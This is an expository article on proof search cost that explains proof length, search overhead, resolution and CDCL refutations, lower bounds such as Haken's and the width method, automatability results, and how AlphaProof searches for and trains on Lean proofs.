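# Evidence from AI theorem provers on reducing proof search cost

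## Proof length, search cost and checking cost

A formal proof is a derivation so complete that a computer can check every step against fixed rules. Programs have searched for such proofs since the 1950s. Some newer ones, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, learn from data which step to try next. Researchers have also applied learned guidance to SAT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula can be made true, and to neural network verifiers, which prove that a network behaves within stated limits. Learned guidance speeds up some of these programs on some problems. What this speed-up means for the cost of a proof is less clear, because "cost" can mean the proof's length, the computation used to find it, or the computation used to check it.

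Proof length only makes sense relative to a proof system, a fixed set of rules for writing proofs. *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems* (Cook and Reckhow, 1979) gave the definition that the field still uses. Every true claim of the relevant kind must have a proof in the system, no false claim may have one, and a computer must be able to check any proof in time polynomial in its length (the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length). A claim usually has many proofs in a given system. Its shortest proof length, the smallest of their lengths, depends only on the claim and the rules, so a better search method cannot change it.

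Search cost is all the computation spent to find a proof, failed attempts included. It can never fall below the shortest proof length, a point that Krajíček (2021), in *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search*, treats as obvious: a program that outputs a proof has at least to write it down. The ratio of the two is the search overhead:

search overhead = search cost / shortest proof length

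The overhead is the search cost divided by the length of the shortest proof, both measured in proof steps. An overhead of 1 would mean that the program wrote out a shortest proof with no wasted steps. For most interesting theorems, nobody knows the length of the shortest proof, so the overhead is also unknown. Dividing the search cost by the length of a known proof gives only a lower limit on the overhead, since a shorter proof may exist.

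Checking a proof takes little computation relative to the proof's length by definition, but checking a very long proof can still take a lot. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a machine-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a proof-checking language. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts the proof at 13 million lines, which the AI generated in 11 days. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Lean blog Xena, reports that the blogger's own machine ran out of memory and that the code compiled only on one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The AI worked from mathematics that people had already published, so the 11 days exclude most of the work of discovery. The shortest possible proof may also be shorter than 13 million lines. Hales mentions another Lean proof, about sphere packing in 24 dimensions,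 that was pruned from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000.

### SAT, UNSAT, NP and coNP

*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses Sudoku to illustrate the gap between finding a solution and checking it. Solving a puzzle can be painstaking, but checking a completed grid takes seconds. Boolean formulas show the same gap and a second one that matters more here.

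A Boolean formula combines variables, each true or false, with "and", "or" and "not". The formula is SAT if some assignment of values makes it true, and UNSAT if none does. Buss and Nordström (2019) point out in *Proof Complexity and SAT Solving* that a SAT formula always has a short proof that it is SAT, namely a satisfying assignment, which anyone can check by substituting the values. An UNSAT formula has no obvious counterpart. A table showing that every assignment fails is a valid proof, but with 100 variables it would have 2^100 rows, about 10^30, which is too many to write down. A usable proof has to rule out enormous numbers of assignments at once. Many UNSAT formulas do have such proofs, but the definition of UNSAT does not provide one.

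Complexity theorists describe this contrast with the classes NP and coNP. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate of polynomial length that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is this formula satisfiable?" is in NP because a satisfying assignment is such a certificate. coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a certificate. "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" is in coNP because a satisfying assignment shows that the answer is no.

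Cook and Reckhow proved that NP equals coNP exactly when some proof system has a polynomial-length proof for every UNSAT formula. They stated this for tautologies, which are formulas that every assignment makes true, but the two versions are equivalent because a formula is UNSAT exactly when its negation is a tautology. They conjectured that no conventional system has polynomial-length proofs for all these formulas. *Simple Hard Instances for Low-Depth Algebraic Proofs* (2022) describes much of the later field as an attempt to prove this for increasingly strong systems. Proving it for every possible system would show that NP differs from coNP.

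The more famous P versus NP question is about how hard solutions are to find. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer from scratch in polynomial time, and if P equalled NP, a fast method would exist for solving anything that is fast to check. The question was still open in late November 2026. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he was 96% confident that P and NP differ, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the stronger conjecture that SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. If NP differs from coNP, then P differs from NP. Nobody has shown the converse, so a proof that P differs from NP would not by itself settle whether every UNSAT formula has a short proof.

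### A refutation and its search tree

A refutation is a proof that a formula is UNSAT. The proof system behind most SAT solvers, resolution, works on clauses, which are variables or negated variables joined by "or", and it has one rule:

from (A or x) and (B or not x), derive (A or B).

The rule is sound because x has to be true or false. If x is true, the clause (B or not x) can hold only through B; if x is false, (A or x) can hold only through A. A refutation keeps deriving clauses until it reaches the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies. Take the formula that requires (x or y), (not x or y) and (not y) all at once:

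1. (x or y), given
2. (not x or y), given
3. (not y), given
4. (y), from 1 and 2
5. the empty clause, from 3 and 4

This refutation has length 5, counting clauses as Buss and Nordström do. No shorter one exists, because the formula becomes satisfiable if any of the three given clauses is removed. A refutation therefore has to use all three, and combining three clauses into one takes two applications of the rule.

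A program could reach the same verdict by trying cases:

```
split on y
├── y true:  (not y) fails
└── y false: split on x
    ├── x true:  (not x or y) fails
    └── x false: (x or y) fails
```

The tree is the refutation when read from the bottom up. The leaves are the given clauses, the split on x combines two of them into (y), and the split on y combines (y) with (not y) into the empty clause. Buss and Nordström describe this correspondence for DPLL, the backtracking search from the early 1960s that today's solvers build on. A failed DPLL search with S nodes yields a resolution refutation with at most S clauses. The refutation is "tree-like", meaning that a clause needed in two places has to appear twice.

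The tree has five nodes because the program split on y first. If it had started with x, it would have needed a separate split on y under each value of x, and the tree would have had seven nodes. The shortest proof has 5 steps, so the overhead would have been 7/5 = 1.4. The branching rule determines which variable to split on, and it hardly matters with only two variables. In a deep tree the solver makes this choice many times, and a poor choice near the top can make it repeat the same work in every branch below.

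Modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which adds a clause after each dead end so that the solver need not explore the same impossible combination again. CDCL proofs need not be tree-shaped, but in the basic form of CDCL they are still resolution proofs. Buss and Nordström explain that when such a solver reports UNSAT, the formula has a resolution refutation of size polynomial in the number of clauses the solver learned. The length of the shortest resolution proof therefore limits how much any branching rule can speed up the solver.

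### What Lean checks

Most mathematics is hard to express in Boolean clauses. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which a person or an AI writes definitions, statements and proofs as code. A small core, the kernel, checks each step of a proof against the rules of type theory, an alternative to set theory as a logical foundation. Proofs can cite earlier results from a shared library called mathlib, which according to Hales holds nearly 300,000 theorems, so the line count of a Lean proof depends partly on what the library already contains. The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the theorem people had in mind. Mismatches are easy to introduce. Xena gives the example of a natural-looking Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this statement as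 well formed, but no proof of it will compile.

### Branch and bound for neural networks

Verifying a neural network means proving a claim of the form "for every input in this region, the output has this property". For example, the region might contain all images that differ from a given photograph by at most some small amount per pixel, and the property might be that the network's label stays the same. Such claims are hard to prove because of ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron that outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. Without ReLUs the network would be linear, and linear programming, a standard method, could efficiently prove or disprove the claim. A ReLU is unstable if it may be either on (its input is positive) or off within the region. An exact proof may have to treat both cases for each unstable ReLU, so k unstable ReLUs give up to 2^k combinations.

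Branch and bound avoids listing every case by first computing a quick-to-compute bound on the output and splitting into cases only where that bound is too weak. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −2 and 2. One hidden neuron computes a = max(x1 + x2, 0), the other computes b = max(−x1 − x2, 0), and the output is y = −a − b. The claim is that y always exceeds −5. Bounding a and b separately gives each a maximum of 4, which shows only that y ≥ −8, so the method splits on whether the first neuron is on or off. If it is on, x1 + x2 is at least zero, so b is zero and y is at least −4. If it is off, a is zero and y is again at least −4. The claim holds in both cases, and the finished tree of cases is the proof.

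The claim that a network never does X on any input in a given region has the form of an UNSAT claim. Bunel and colleagues write down the conditions that a counterexample would have to meet (the input lies in the region, each neuron computes what it should, the output violates the property) and ask whether anything satisfies them all. The variables are real numbers instead of truth values, but the asymmetry is the same. A single bad input shows that the claim is false, and one run of the network confirms it. To show that the claim is true, the verifier has to prove that no bad input exists, and Bunel and colleagues stress that a long search that finds none is not a proof.

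### Three ways to lower the cost

Rearranging the definition of overhead gives

search cost = shortest proof length × search overhead,

and there are three things one can change in it.

Better search reduces the overhead but does not change the length of the shortest proof. Examples include splitting on y before x in the three-clause formula and adding any learned branching rule to a solver whose other rules stay the same. The possible improvement is limited because the overhead cannot fall below 1.

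A different proof system can shorten the proof itself. The standard example is the pigeonhole formula, an UNSAT formula stating that n pigeons fit into n − 1 holes with no hole shared. *The Cook-Reckhow definition* (Krajíček, 2019) recounts that resolution refutations of these formulas grow exponentially with n, while stronger systems that can introduce abbreviations for formulas need only polynomial length. The toy network shows the same effect on a small scale. A slightly more careful bound places each neuron's output below a sloping line: a ≤ (x1 + x2 + 4)/2 and b ≤ (4 − x1 − x2)/2. These bounds add up to 4, which gives y ≥ −4 without a split. However, changing systems may increase the overhead while shortening the proof, because some claims have short proofs that still take a long time to find.

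Another option is to prove a different, easier claim. Bunel and colleagues observe that the difficulty of verification depends on both the size of the network and how large a perturbation the region allows. A verifier can therefore often finish sooner on a smaller region, and an engineer can also train a network that is easier to verify. Both are sensible as long as nobody mistakes the new claim for the original one. In formal mathematics, the switch can be hard to spot. Xena reports that of roughly 290 OpenAI papers with accompanying Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announced a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covered only a corollary. OpenAI had not said otherwise, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might well have assumed that the proof of the conjecture itself had been checked.

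### Why one hard instance is not enough

A family of claims of growing size has "no short proofs" in a given proof system if the length of the shortest proofs grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the claim. *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning* (2011) defines the length of the shortest refutation for a single unsatisfiable formula, and a growth rate only for a sequence of formulas.

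The length of one proof, however large, doesn't show how fast proof length grows with formula size. Suppose that the shortest refutation of a formula of size 1,000 has a trillion steps. Since a trillion is 1,000 to the fourth power, the formula could belong to a family whose proofs grow polynomially, as the fourth power of size, or to one whose proofs grow exponentially. The proof system matters just as much, because adding the formula's negation as an axiom cuts the proof to about one line. Krajíček's 2021 paper describes a prover that uses a stronger proof system to shorten proofs for a whole family of formulas. It recognises pigeonhole formulas, prints a ready-made proof in the stronger system, and handles every other formula as before. On paper it beats the original prover, although the only addition is a special case for one type of formula.

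A solver's failure on one instance also does not establish that the proof is long. Buss and Nordström note that the best solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with hundreds of thousands or millions of variables, but that people can construct formulas with a few hundred variables that these solvers cannot solve. A timeout on one of the small formulas does not by itself show whether the shortest refutation is astronomically long or is short and the solver failed to find it. Similarly, success on a single famous problem does not show how proof lengths grow across a family of statements. The Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic mathematician proved with the company's AI in November 2026, is a single statement, so its proof provides only one case in any given proof system, however hard it was to find.

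## What complexity theory says better search can and cannot achieve

A theorem can cover a whole family of formulas and every program that might search for their proofs, so it can settle questions that a single instance cannot. Some of the relevant theorems are unconditional, while others depend on an unproved assumption, usually that P differs from NP. The difference matters because a conditional theorem no longer supports its conclusion if the assumption turns out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, another widely used assumption of this kind, also remains unproved.

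### Pigeonhole formulas

The pigeonhole formula for n pigeons and n − 1 holes has one variable for each pair of a pigeon and a hole, and the variable is true if that pigeon sits in that hole. Its clauses require every pigeon to have at least one hole and forbid any two pigeons to share one. Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved unconditionally that no polynomial in the size of these formulas bounds the length of their shortest resolution refutations. Beame, in *Proof Complexity and Its Applications*, gives a simpler proof, which shows that every resolution refutation of the formula has at least 2^(n/20) clauses.

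With 100 pigeons, this bound is 2^5 = 32, which is less than the number of clauses in the formula. With 1,000 pigeons, it is about 10^15, but the formula has about half a billion clauses. The theorem therefore establishes how proof length grows but guarantees very little about small cases, although they may well be hard too.

### The width method

Haken's argument was built around the pigeonhole principle. In 1999 Eli Ben-Sasson and Avi Wigderson found a more general method, which Buss and Nordström report yields almost all known lower bounds on resolution length. It uses width, the number of literals (variables or negated variables) in the largest clause of a refutation. A formula with a short refutation also has a fairly narrow one, so proving that a formula has no narrow refutation shows that it has no short one.

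Beame's version of the first half goes like this:

1. Take a refutation with S clauses over n variables, and call a clause wide if it has at least W literals.
2. There are 2n possible literals and each wide clause contains at least W of them, so some literal z appears in at least a fraction W/2n of the wide clauses.
3. Set z to true everywhere. Every clause containing z now holds automatically and drops out, and the remaining clauses refute the formula with z fixed as true.
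4. Repeat until no wide clause is left. This takes about (2n/W) × ln S rounds.
5. Undo the assignments one at a time. Without the assumption that z is true, the refutation from step 3 becomes a derivation of the clause (not z), and its clauses grow by at most one literal. Resolving (not z) with the given clauses removes z from them. What remains is a formula with one variable fewer, to which the same procedure applies.

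The best choice of W gives a refutation of width at most about 2√(2n ln S), provided that the given clauses are short. The narrow refutation may be much longer than the original, but this does no harm because the argument uses only its width. Turning the inequality around gives

S ≥ exp(w² / 8n),

where w is the smallest width that any refutation of the formula can have. If every refutation of some formula with 100,000 variables contains a clause of at least 10,000 literals, then every refutation has at least e^125 clauses, or about 10^54.

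The second half of the argument has to show that w is large. Each clause D in a refutation has a count, which is the smallest number of given clauses that together imply D. A given clause has a count of 1, and a clause derived by resolution has at most the sum of its parents' counts. Suppose the empty clause has a count above some number r. We can walk back from it to a given clause, always moving to the parent with the larger count. The count falls by at most half at each step, so the walk must pass through a clause with a count between r/2 and r.

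This D is wide if the formula is well spread out, meaning that any group of up to r given clauses has many variables that occur in only one clause of the group. If x is such a variable in a smallest group that implies D, and C is the clause containing it, then some assignment makes D false while satisfying every clause in the group except C, because no smaller group implies D. Flipping x makes C true and changes no other clause in the group, so the whole group holds and D must hold as well. Only x has changed, so D must contain x, and likewise every other such variable. The empty clause contains no variables, so by the same reasoning no group of r or fewer clauses can imply it, and its count is above r.

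A large width does not always mean a long proof. The inequality gives no useful lower bound on proof length when w is around √n, and Buss and Nordström describe formulas in this range that have short refutations even though every refutation contains a fairly wide clause. These formulas state that some finite ordering has no smallest element.

The inequality also gives no useful bound for the plain pigeonhole formulas, since they have about n² variables and refutations of width proportional to n. Beame restricts each pigeon to five holes picked at random, which leaves about 5n variables while the necessary width is still proportional to n. Fixing variables never lengthens a refutation, so the exponential bound for the restricted formula also holds for the original one.

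### Random formulas

Pigeonhole formulas are artificial, and one might hope that hard formulas are rare. For random formulas they are not. Draw m clauses at random, each with three literals, over n variables. Any fixed assignment satisfies one such clause with probability 7/8, so on average 2^n × (7/8)^m assignments satisfy them all. Above about 5.2 clauses per variable this average shrinks to zero as n grows, and almost all the formulas are UNSAT. (Buss and Nordström put the ratio that suffices lower, at about 4.5.)

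Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in 1988 that, at any fixed ratio in this range, the probability that one of these formulas needs a resolution refutation of length exponential in n tends to 1 as n grows. This theorem is also unconditional. The width method gives a short proof of it, because small groups of random clauses share few variables, which makes random formulas well spread out.

Adding clauses makes refutation easier, because the exponent in Beame's bound shrinks as the ratio rises. Even so, random three-literal formulas have no polynomial-length resolution refutations, with probability tending to 1, when the number of clauses grows somewhat more slowly than n^1.5. Fleming, Pankratov and colleagues (2020) note that random formulas also lack short proofs in some other systems, such as polynomial calculus, which reasons with polynomial equations.

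The result shows that long proofs also occur outside a few contrived families of formulas. It does not apply to formulas from industry, which come from circuits and programs and look very different from random ones.

### From a solver run to a refutation

These bounds apply to SAT solvers because a CDCL run on an UNSAT formula contains a resolution refutation. Atserias, Fichte and Thurley (2014) explain how this refutation arises in *Clause-Learning Algorithms with Many Restarts and Bounded-Width Resolution*. Some of the solver's assignments are decisions, which the branching rule chooses. Others are forced because all but one literal of some clause are false, so the last one has to be true. When every literal of a clause is false, the solver goes through its assignments in reverse order, skipping the decisions. At each forced assignment, it resolves the current clause with the clause that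 forced the assignment, if both contain the assigned variable.

Suppose that a formula contains (x or y), (x or not y or z) and (not y or not z), and that the solver decides to make x false. The first clause forces y to be true, the second then forces z to be true, and the third fails. Going backwards:

1. (not y or not z), the clause that failed
2. (x or not y), from 1 and (x or not y or z)
3. (x), from 2 and (x or y)

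The solver learns the clause (x), so it never tries x = false again. The decision to try x = false led to this clause but is not a step in the derivation. When a conflict occurs with no decisions in force, the same procedure derives the empty clause, which completes the refutation.

Each conflict adds at most n resolution steps, since the solver assigns each of the n variables at most once before the conflict. A run with c conflicts on a formula with m clauses therefore yields a refutation of at most m + cn clauses. If L is the length of the shortest refutation, then

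c ≥ (L − m) / n.

Any basic CDCL solver thus needs at least about 10^12 conflicts to refute a formula with 1,000 variables whose shortest refutation has 10^15 clauses. This bound holds even if an oracle makes the best possible choice at every decision.

Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche (2009), in *On the Power of Clause-Learning SAT Solvers with Restarts*, proved that a CDCL solver with ideal decisions can refute an unsatisfiable formula in a number of steps polynomial in the length of its shortest resolution refutation. Buss and Nordström explain that the solver works through the clauses of a shortest refutation in order. For each one, it makes decisions that falsify all the clause's literals, reaches a conflict, learns a clause and restarts, repeating this until the learned clauses allow every unit propagation that the target clause would. The solver would already need the refutation to choose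 these decisions. The theorem therefore proves that good decisions exist, which is encouraging for anyone training a branching rule, but it doesn't show how to find them. It also assumes that the solver keeps every clause it learns, while real solvers delete most of them to save memory and time.

Atserias and colleagues drop the assumption of ideal decisions and obtain a weaker guarantee. If a formula with n variables has a refutation of width k, a solver that restarts often and decides at random will, with high probability, prove it unsatisfiable after at most on the order of n^(2k+2) conflicts. This bound is polynomial for fixed k, but with k = 3 and 1,000 variables it is around 10^24. It is mostly an open question how well the commonly used hand-made branching rules perform. Buss and Nordström mention a result that these rules can be exponentially worse than random decisions on some satisfiable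 formulas, so better rules are possible for at least some formulas.

### Solvers that use more than resolution

The limit holds only while the solver uses nothing but resolution steps. In the slides *Proof Complexity*, Buss (2021) uses the word "mostly" to qualify the statement that CDCL solvers implicitly find resolution refutations. Many solvers simplify the formula before or during the search, and some of these simplifications are not resolution steps. DRAT, the standard format for recording such runs, allows steps as strong as extended resolution, which adds the abbreviations that make short pigeonhole proofs possible.

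Using symmetry can also shorten proofs. Swapping two pigeons leaves the pigeonhole formula unchanged, so a solver that uses this symmetry can derive one clause and add its symmetric copies without repeating the work. *The Power of Small Symmetries* (Gaevoy, 2026) shows that even symmetries that move only a few variables give short proofs of some formulas that are exponentially hard for resolution. Exponential lower bounds are known for systems that use only the symmetries of the original formula or of parts of it. For systems that may also apply symmetries to newly derived clauses, nobody has proved a superpolynomial lower bound despite two decades of trying.

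DRAT can imitate extended resolution, but Buss and Nordström call this ability purely theoretical so far. They observe that formulas with long resolution proofs often remain hard in practice, even for solvers with preprocessing.

Satisfiable formulas are a larger exception. Bounds on refutations do not rule out a solver finding a satisfying assignment immediately, so a learned branching rule could bring enormous gains on SAT instances without contradicting any of these theorems. Benchmarks that mix SAT and UNSAT instances can hide the difference in gains between the two.

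### When a short refutation exists but is hard to find

Some formulas are hard to refute because all their refutations are long, but a formula may also have a short refutation that no program can find in reasonable time. A proof system is automatable if some algorithm, given any UNSAT formula of size r whose shortest refutation has length s, finds a refutation, not necessarily a shortest one, in time polynomial in r + s. This time limit grows with s, so the algorithm may take exponentially long when the shortest refutation is exponentially long.

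Atserias and Müller (2019), in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard*, proved that resolution is not automatable unless P = NP. This theorem is conditional, though on about the weakest assumption one could ask for, because resolution is automatable if P = NP. Their proof shows how to turn an automating algorithm into a fast method for SAT:

1. Start with a formula F and ask whether it is satisfiable.
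2. Write a second formula, G, which states that F has a resolution refutation of a certain polynomial length.
3. If F is satisfiable, G is false and has a short refutation. Take an assignment that satisfies F. It satisfies each line of the supposed refutation in turn, until it reaches the last line, the empty clause, which nothing satisfies.
4. If F is UNSAT, refuting G means proving that F has no refutation of that length. Resolution needs an exponentially long proof for this, if it can do it at all.
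5. Run the automating algorithm on G for a fixed polynomial time. It finds a refutation exactly when F is satisfiable.

Step 4 is the hard part. Atserias and Müller could not prove the lower bound for the most natural version of G and had to use a more complicated one. If G has size r, its shortest refutation is either only slightly longer than r or longer than roughly 2^√r, and telling the two cases apart is as hard as SAT. So under the same assumption, no fast algorithm can even roughly estimate the length of the shortest refutation.

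Mertz and colleagues had earlier proved that resolution cannot be automated within a certain slightly superpolynomial time unless the Exponential Time Hypothesis fails. The hypothesis has now failed, so their theorem no longer rules anything out. The theorem of Atserias and Müller still applies because it assumes only P ≠ NP. Their versions for longer running times rest on stronger assumptions, but refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not by itself contradict those.

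The width method also gives a search algorithm with a guaranteed time bound. It derives every clause of up to three literals, then every clause of up to four, and so on until the empty clause appears. A formula with a short refutation also has a narrow one, which limits how long this search takes. According to Beame, if a formula has a tree-like refutation of size S and its given clauses are short, the search takes time at most about S^(log n). For general refutations the guarantee is much weaker, with √n in the exponent, but when a short refutation exists, the search is still far faster than trying all 2^n assignments.

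All of this concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, then for every branching rule, learned or not, there are formulas with short refutations on which the solver fails to find one quickly. The theorem doesn't show that such formulas arise in chip design or software testing. The ones in its proof encode statements about the refutations of other formulas and look rather unlike what an engineer would write. A learned rule could therefore have a low search overhead on every formula its users care about. Sidorov, van der Linden and colleagues (2024), in *How to discover short, shorter, and the shortest proofs of unsatisfiability*, found that on small random formulas with at least 30 clauses, proofs from the solver CaDiCaL were typically at least 50% longer than the shortest. That implies an overhead of at least 1.5, far below the exponential gap in the theorem. However, the formulas were tiny, and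 the figure leaves out failed search.

Moving to a stronger proof system may shorten proofs without making them easier to find. *Failure of Feasible Disjunction Property for k-DNF Resolution* (2020) extends the NP-hardness result to a system whose lines can be more complex than clauses. Extended Frege is a much stronger system, a textbook-style logic that allows arbitrary formulas as lines and abbreviations for them. Krajíček and Pudlák showed that it is not automatable if RSA is secure. Suppose an RSA ciphertext encrypts a single bit. Extended Frege has short proofs that a ciphertext cannot encrypt both 0 and 1, so if the bit is 0, the claim that it is 1 has a short refutation. A fast proof search would find that refutation and reveal the bit. It is unclear whether P ≠ NP alone would be enough to rule out automating such strong systems, and *The Proof Analysis Problem* (2025) concludes that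 one natural way of extending the Atserias-Müller argument to them is highly unlikely to work.

### What P = NP would change

Haken's theorem applies to a single proof system and does not limit extended resolution. By Cook and Reckhow's theorem, some proof system has short proofs for every UNSAT formula if and only if NP = coNP. This equivalence is unconditional and follows almost directly from the definitions. If such a system exists, its short proofs are certificates that a computer can check quickly, so the problem of deciding whether a formula is UNSAT is in NP. Every problem in coNP can be translated into that one, so coNP is contained in NP, and by symmetry the two are equal. Conversely, if NP = coNP, every UNSAT formula has a short certificate, and the program that checks these certificates counts as a proof system, even if its proofs look nothing like logic.

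In practice, a proof that a solution exists can look very different from a proof that none does. Atserias's *Proof Complexity and Its Relations to SAT-Solving* cites a 2016 result on splitting whole numbers into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple (a² + b² = c²). Such a split exists for the numbers 1 to 7,824, and a list that assigns each number to a group proves it. No split exists for 1 to 7,825, and the computer proof of this took 200 terabytes. Nobody knows whether a much shorter proof exists.

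If P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm decides whether a formula is satisfiable. Beame points out that a record of any correct SAT algorithm's run is a proof, because a checker can verify that each step follows the algorithm. When the polynomial-time algorithm reports UNSAT, its record is therefore a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable, so P = NP would give short proofs as well as fast search. The shortest resolution refutations of the pigeonhole formulas would still be exponentially long, because Haken's theorem is unconditional, so the short proofs would be in a different proof system.

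If P = NP, search would also be efficient in every existing proof system. Whether a claim has a proof of at most s symbols that begins with a given string is a question in NP, because such a proof is itself the certificate. A program that could answer this question quickly would double s until some proof fit within the limit, then build a proof one symbol at a time. The search time would be polynomial in the size of the claim and its shortest proof, but the polynomial might have degree 100, which would make the method useless in practice.

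| | Length of proofs for UNSAT formulas | Finding the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| P = NP | Some system has short proofs for all of them | Possible in polynomial time |
| NP = coNP, but P ≠ NP | Some system has short proofs for all of them | No program is fast on all of them |
| NP ≠ coNP | Every system lacks short proofs for some family | Writing the proofs down already takes superpolynomial time |

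The middle row follows because a program that always found the short proofs quickly would also decide SAT quickly, so P would equal NP. Most complexity theorists expect the bottom row to be the true one.

### Mathematics beyond Boolean formulas

Every unsatisfiable Boolean formula with n variables has a resolution refutation of at most 2^(n+1) − 1 clauses, namely the full tree of cases. Statements of ordinary mathematics have no comparable limit on proof length. In set theory, or any other formal system that can describe computer programs and proves no falsehoods about whether they halt, no computable function of a provable statement's length bounds the length of its shortest proof.

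To see why, suppose that such a function f existed, so that every provable statement of n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols. A computer could then decide whether any statement was provable by computing f(n), listing every string of up to that length and checking whether any of them was a proof. In particular, it could decide whether statements of the form "program p eventually halts" were provable. If p halts, the statement has a proof, because one can write out the run step by step. If p never halts, the statement is false and the system does not prove it. The computer could therefore tell which programs halt, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer can do this in general, so f cannot exist.

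This theorem doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any similar conjecture. For any computable function of a statement's length n, even 2^n or a tower of n twos each in the exponent of the one below, some provable statement has a shortest proof longer than that function allows. The same holds for Lean if the computation its kernel carries out counts towards the length of the proof. The argument doesn't identify natural examples, and most statements that mathematicians care about may have proofs of manageable length.

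Kurt Gödel asked in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann how quickly a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length. If P = NP, the time needed is polynomial in that length. Even then, a mathematician with an unproved statement would not know how long to run the machine, because no computable rule gives a length at which it is safe to conclude that no proof exists.

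## AlphaProof and language-model provers on problems with known proofs

Most tests of AI provers use statements that someone has already proved, usually problems from mathematics competitions, so a proof exists and the program only has to find one. By the end of 2025, the best systems could prove most of the problems in the widely used test sets. For estimating the resources that proof search requires, the share solved matters less than the computation used, including for training.

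### How AlphaProof finds a proof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof as a neural network that guides a search program. The program builds Lean proofs out of tactics, which are commands that change the goal, or what remains to be proved. Some tactics take one simple step, such as splitting the goal "P and Q" into the goals P and Q, while others run a small search.

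The supplement by Hubert and colleagues prints a proof that uses only two tactics. The problem, from the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), takes real numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 that add up to 1 and asks for a proof that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · a^a · b^b · c^c · d^d < 1.

AlphaProof's first tactic uses a standard inequality between weighted averages from mathlib to show that a^a · b^b · c^c · d^d ≤ a² + b² + c² + d². This leaves an inequality between polynomials, which the second tactic, nlinarith, proves by searching for a suitable combination of known inequalities. AlphaProof supplies four cubes, such as (a − b)³, for nlinarith to use in that combination. Counting tactics understates the length of the proof, because the two lines of code generate a longer, detailed argument that Lean's kernel then checks.

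Existing Lean proofs could not provide nearly enough practice for the network to learn which tactics to propose. Google DeepMind first trained it on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 examples from mathlib, each pairing a goal with the tactic a person had used on it. For the main training, a version of the language model Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, with many different translations of each problem. This step, called auto-formalization, makes many mistakes. On 50 representative IMO problems, a single translation was correct 60% of the time. A wrong translation is still useful for practice because it is a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

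AlphaProof trained mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. It tried to prove or disprove statements from this collection, Lean checked the results, and the network learned from the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted. The system gave more search to statements it had previously failed to prove or disprove. Failed attempts used computation but did not enter the training data.

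AlphaProof's network outputs a set of tactics to try and an estimate of how many more tactics the longest branch of the proof needs. If a tactic leaves two goals that need 3 and 10 more tactics, the network should predict 10, not 13. Hubert and colleagues chose this measure because it encourages splits into goals of similar difficulty. It also means that AlphaProof does not optimize for the shortest proof overall.

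The search grows a tree whose nodes are goals and whose edges are tactics. Each round, called a simulation, starts at the original goal and walks down the tree, choosing at every goal the tactic with the highest score:

score = 0.99^(steps left − 1) + exploration bonus

A tactic that seems to be 10 steps from the end of the proof gets 0.91 from the first term, and one that seems to be 100 steps away gets 0.37. The bonus favours tactics the search has rarely tried. At the end of the walk, the network proposes six new tactics, and Lean runs them. The program then discards those that fail and updates the estimates along the path. When a tactic splits a goal into several, the search first tries the one that looks hardest, since work on the others is wasted if that one is unprovable.

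The bonus also depends, but only slightly, on the probability the network assigns to each tactic. With the settings in the supplement, a tactic with a thousandth of another's probability still gets about 97% of the other's weight. The network therefore guides the search mainly through the tactics it proposes and its estimates of the remaining work.

Training reduced how much search AlphaProof needed. The final network solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 simulations each, a rate that early versions did not reach even with far more search. Since the statements and the proof system stayed the same, the improvement came entirely from lower search overhead.

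### Training on variants of one problem

When tree search doesn't solve a problem, AlphaProof trains further on that problem and variants of it. Gemini writes the variants, including special cases, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous statements, and builds on promising ones until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of the network trains on them and the original problem in the same way as before, and stops working on the original once Lean accepts a proof.

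Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. An easy variant may need the same trick as the target, so proving the variant can make the network more likely to propose that trick for the target. Unlike the earlier, general training, this training is for a particular target, or a group of targets that share a run, so its computation counts toward their search cost.

AlphaProof used this method at the 2024 IMO. The developers stopped the general training before the problems were released, and experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four of these required an answer, such as a description of all functions with some property, as well as a proof. Gemini produced 500 candidate answers for each, and AlphaProof tried to refute them with searches of up to ten minutes. This eliminated 99% of the wrong answers for one problem and 98% for another, but only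 7% for Problem 6, the hardest in the competition.

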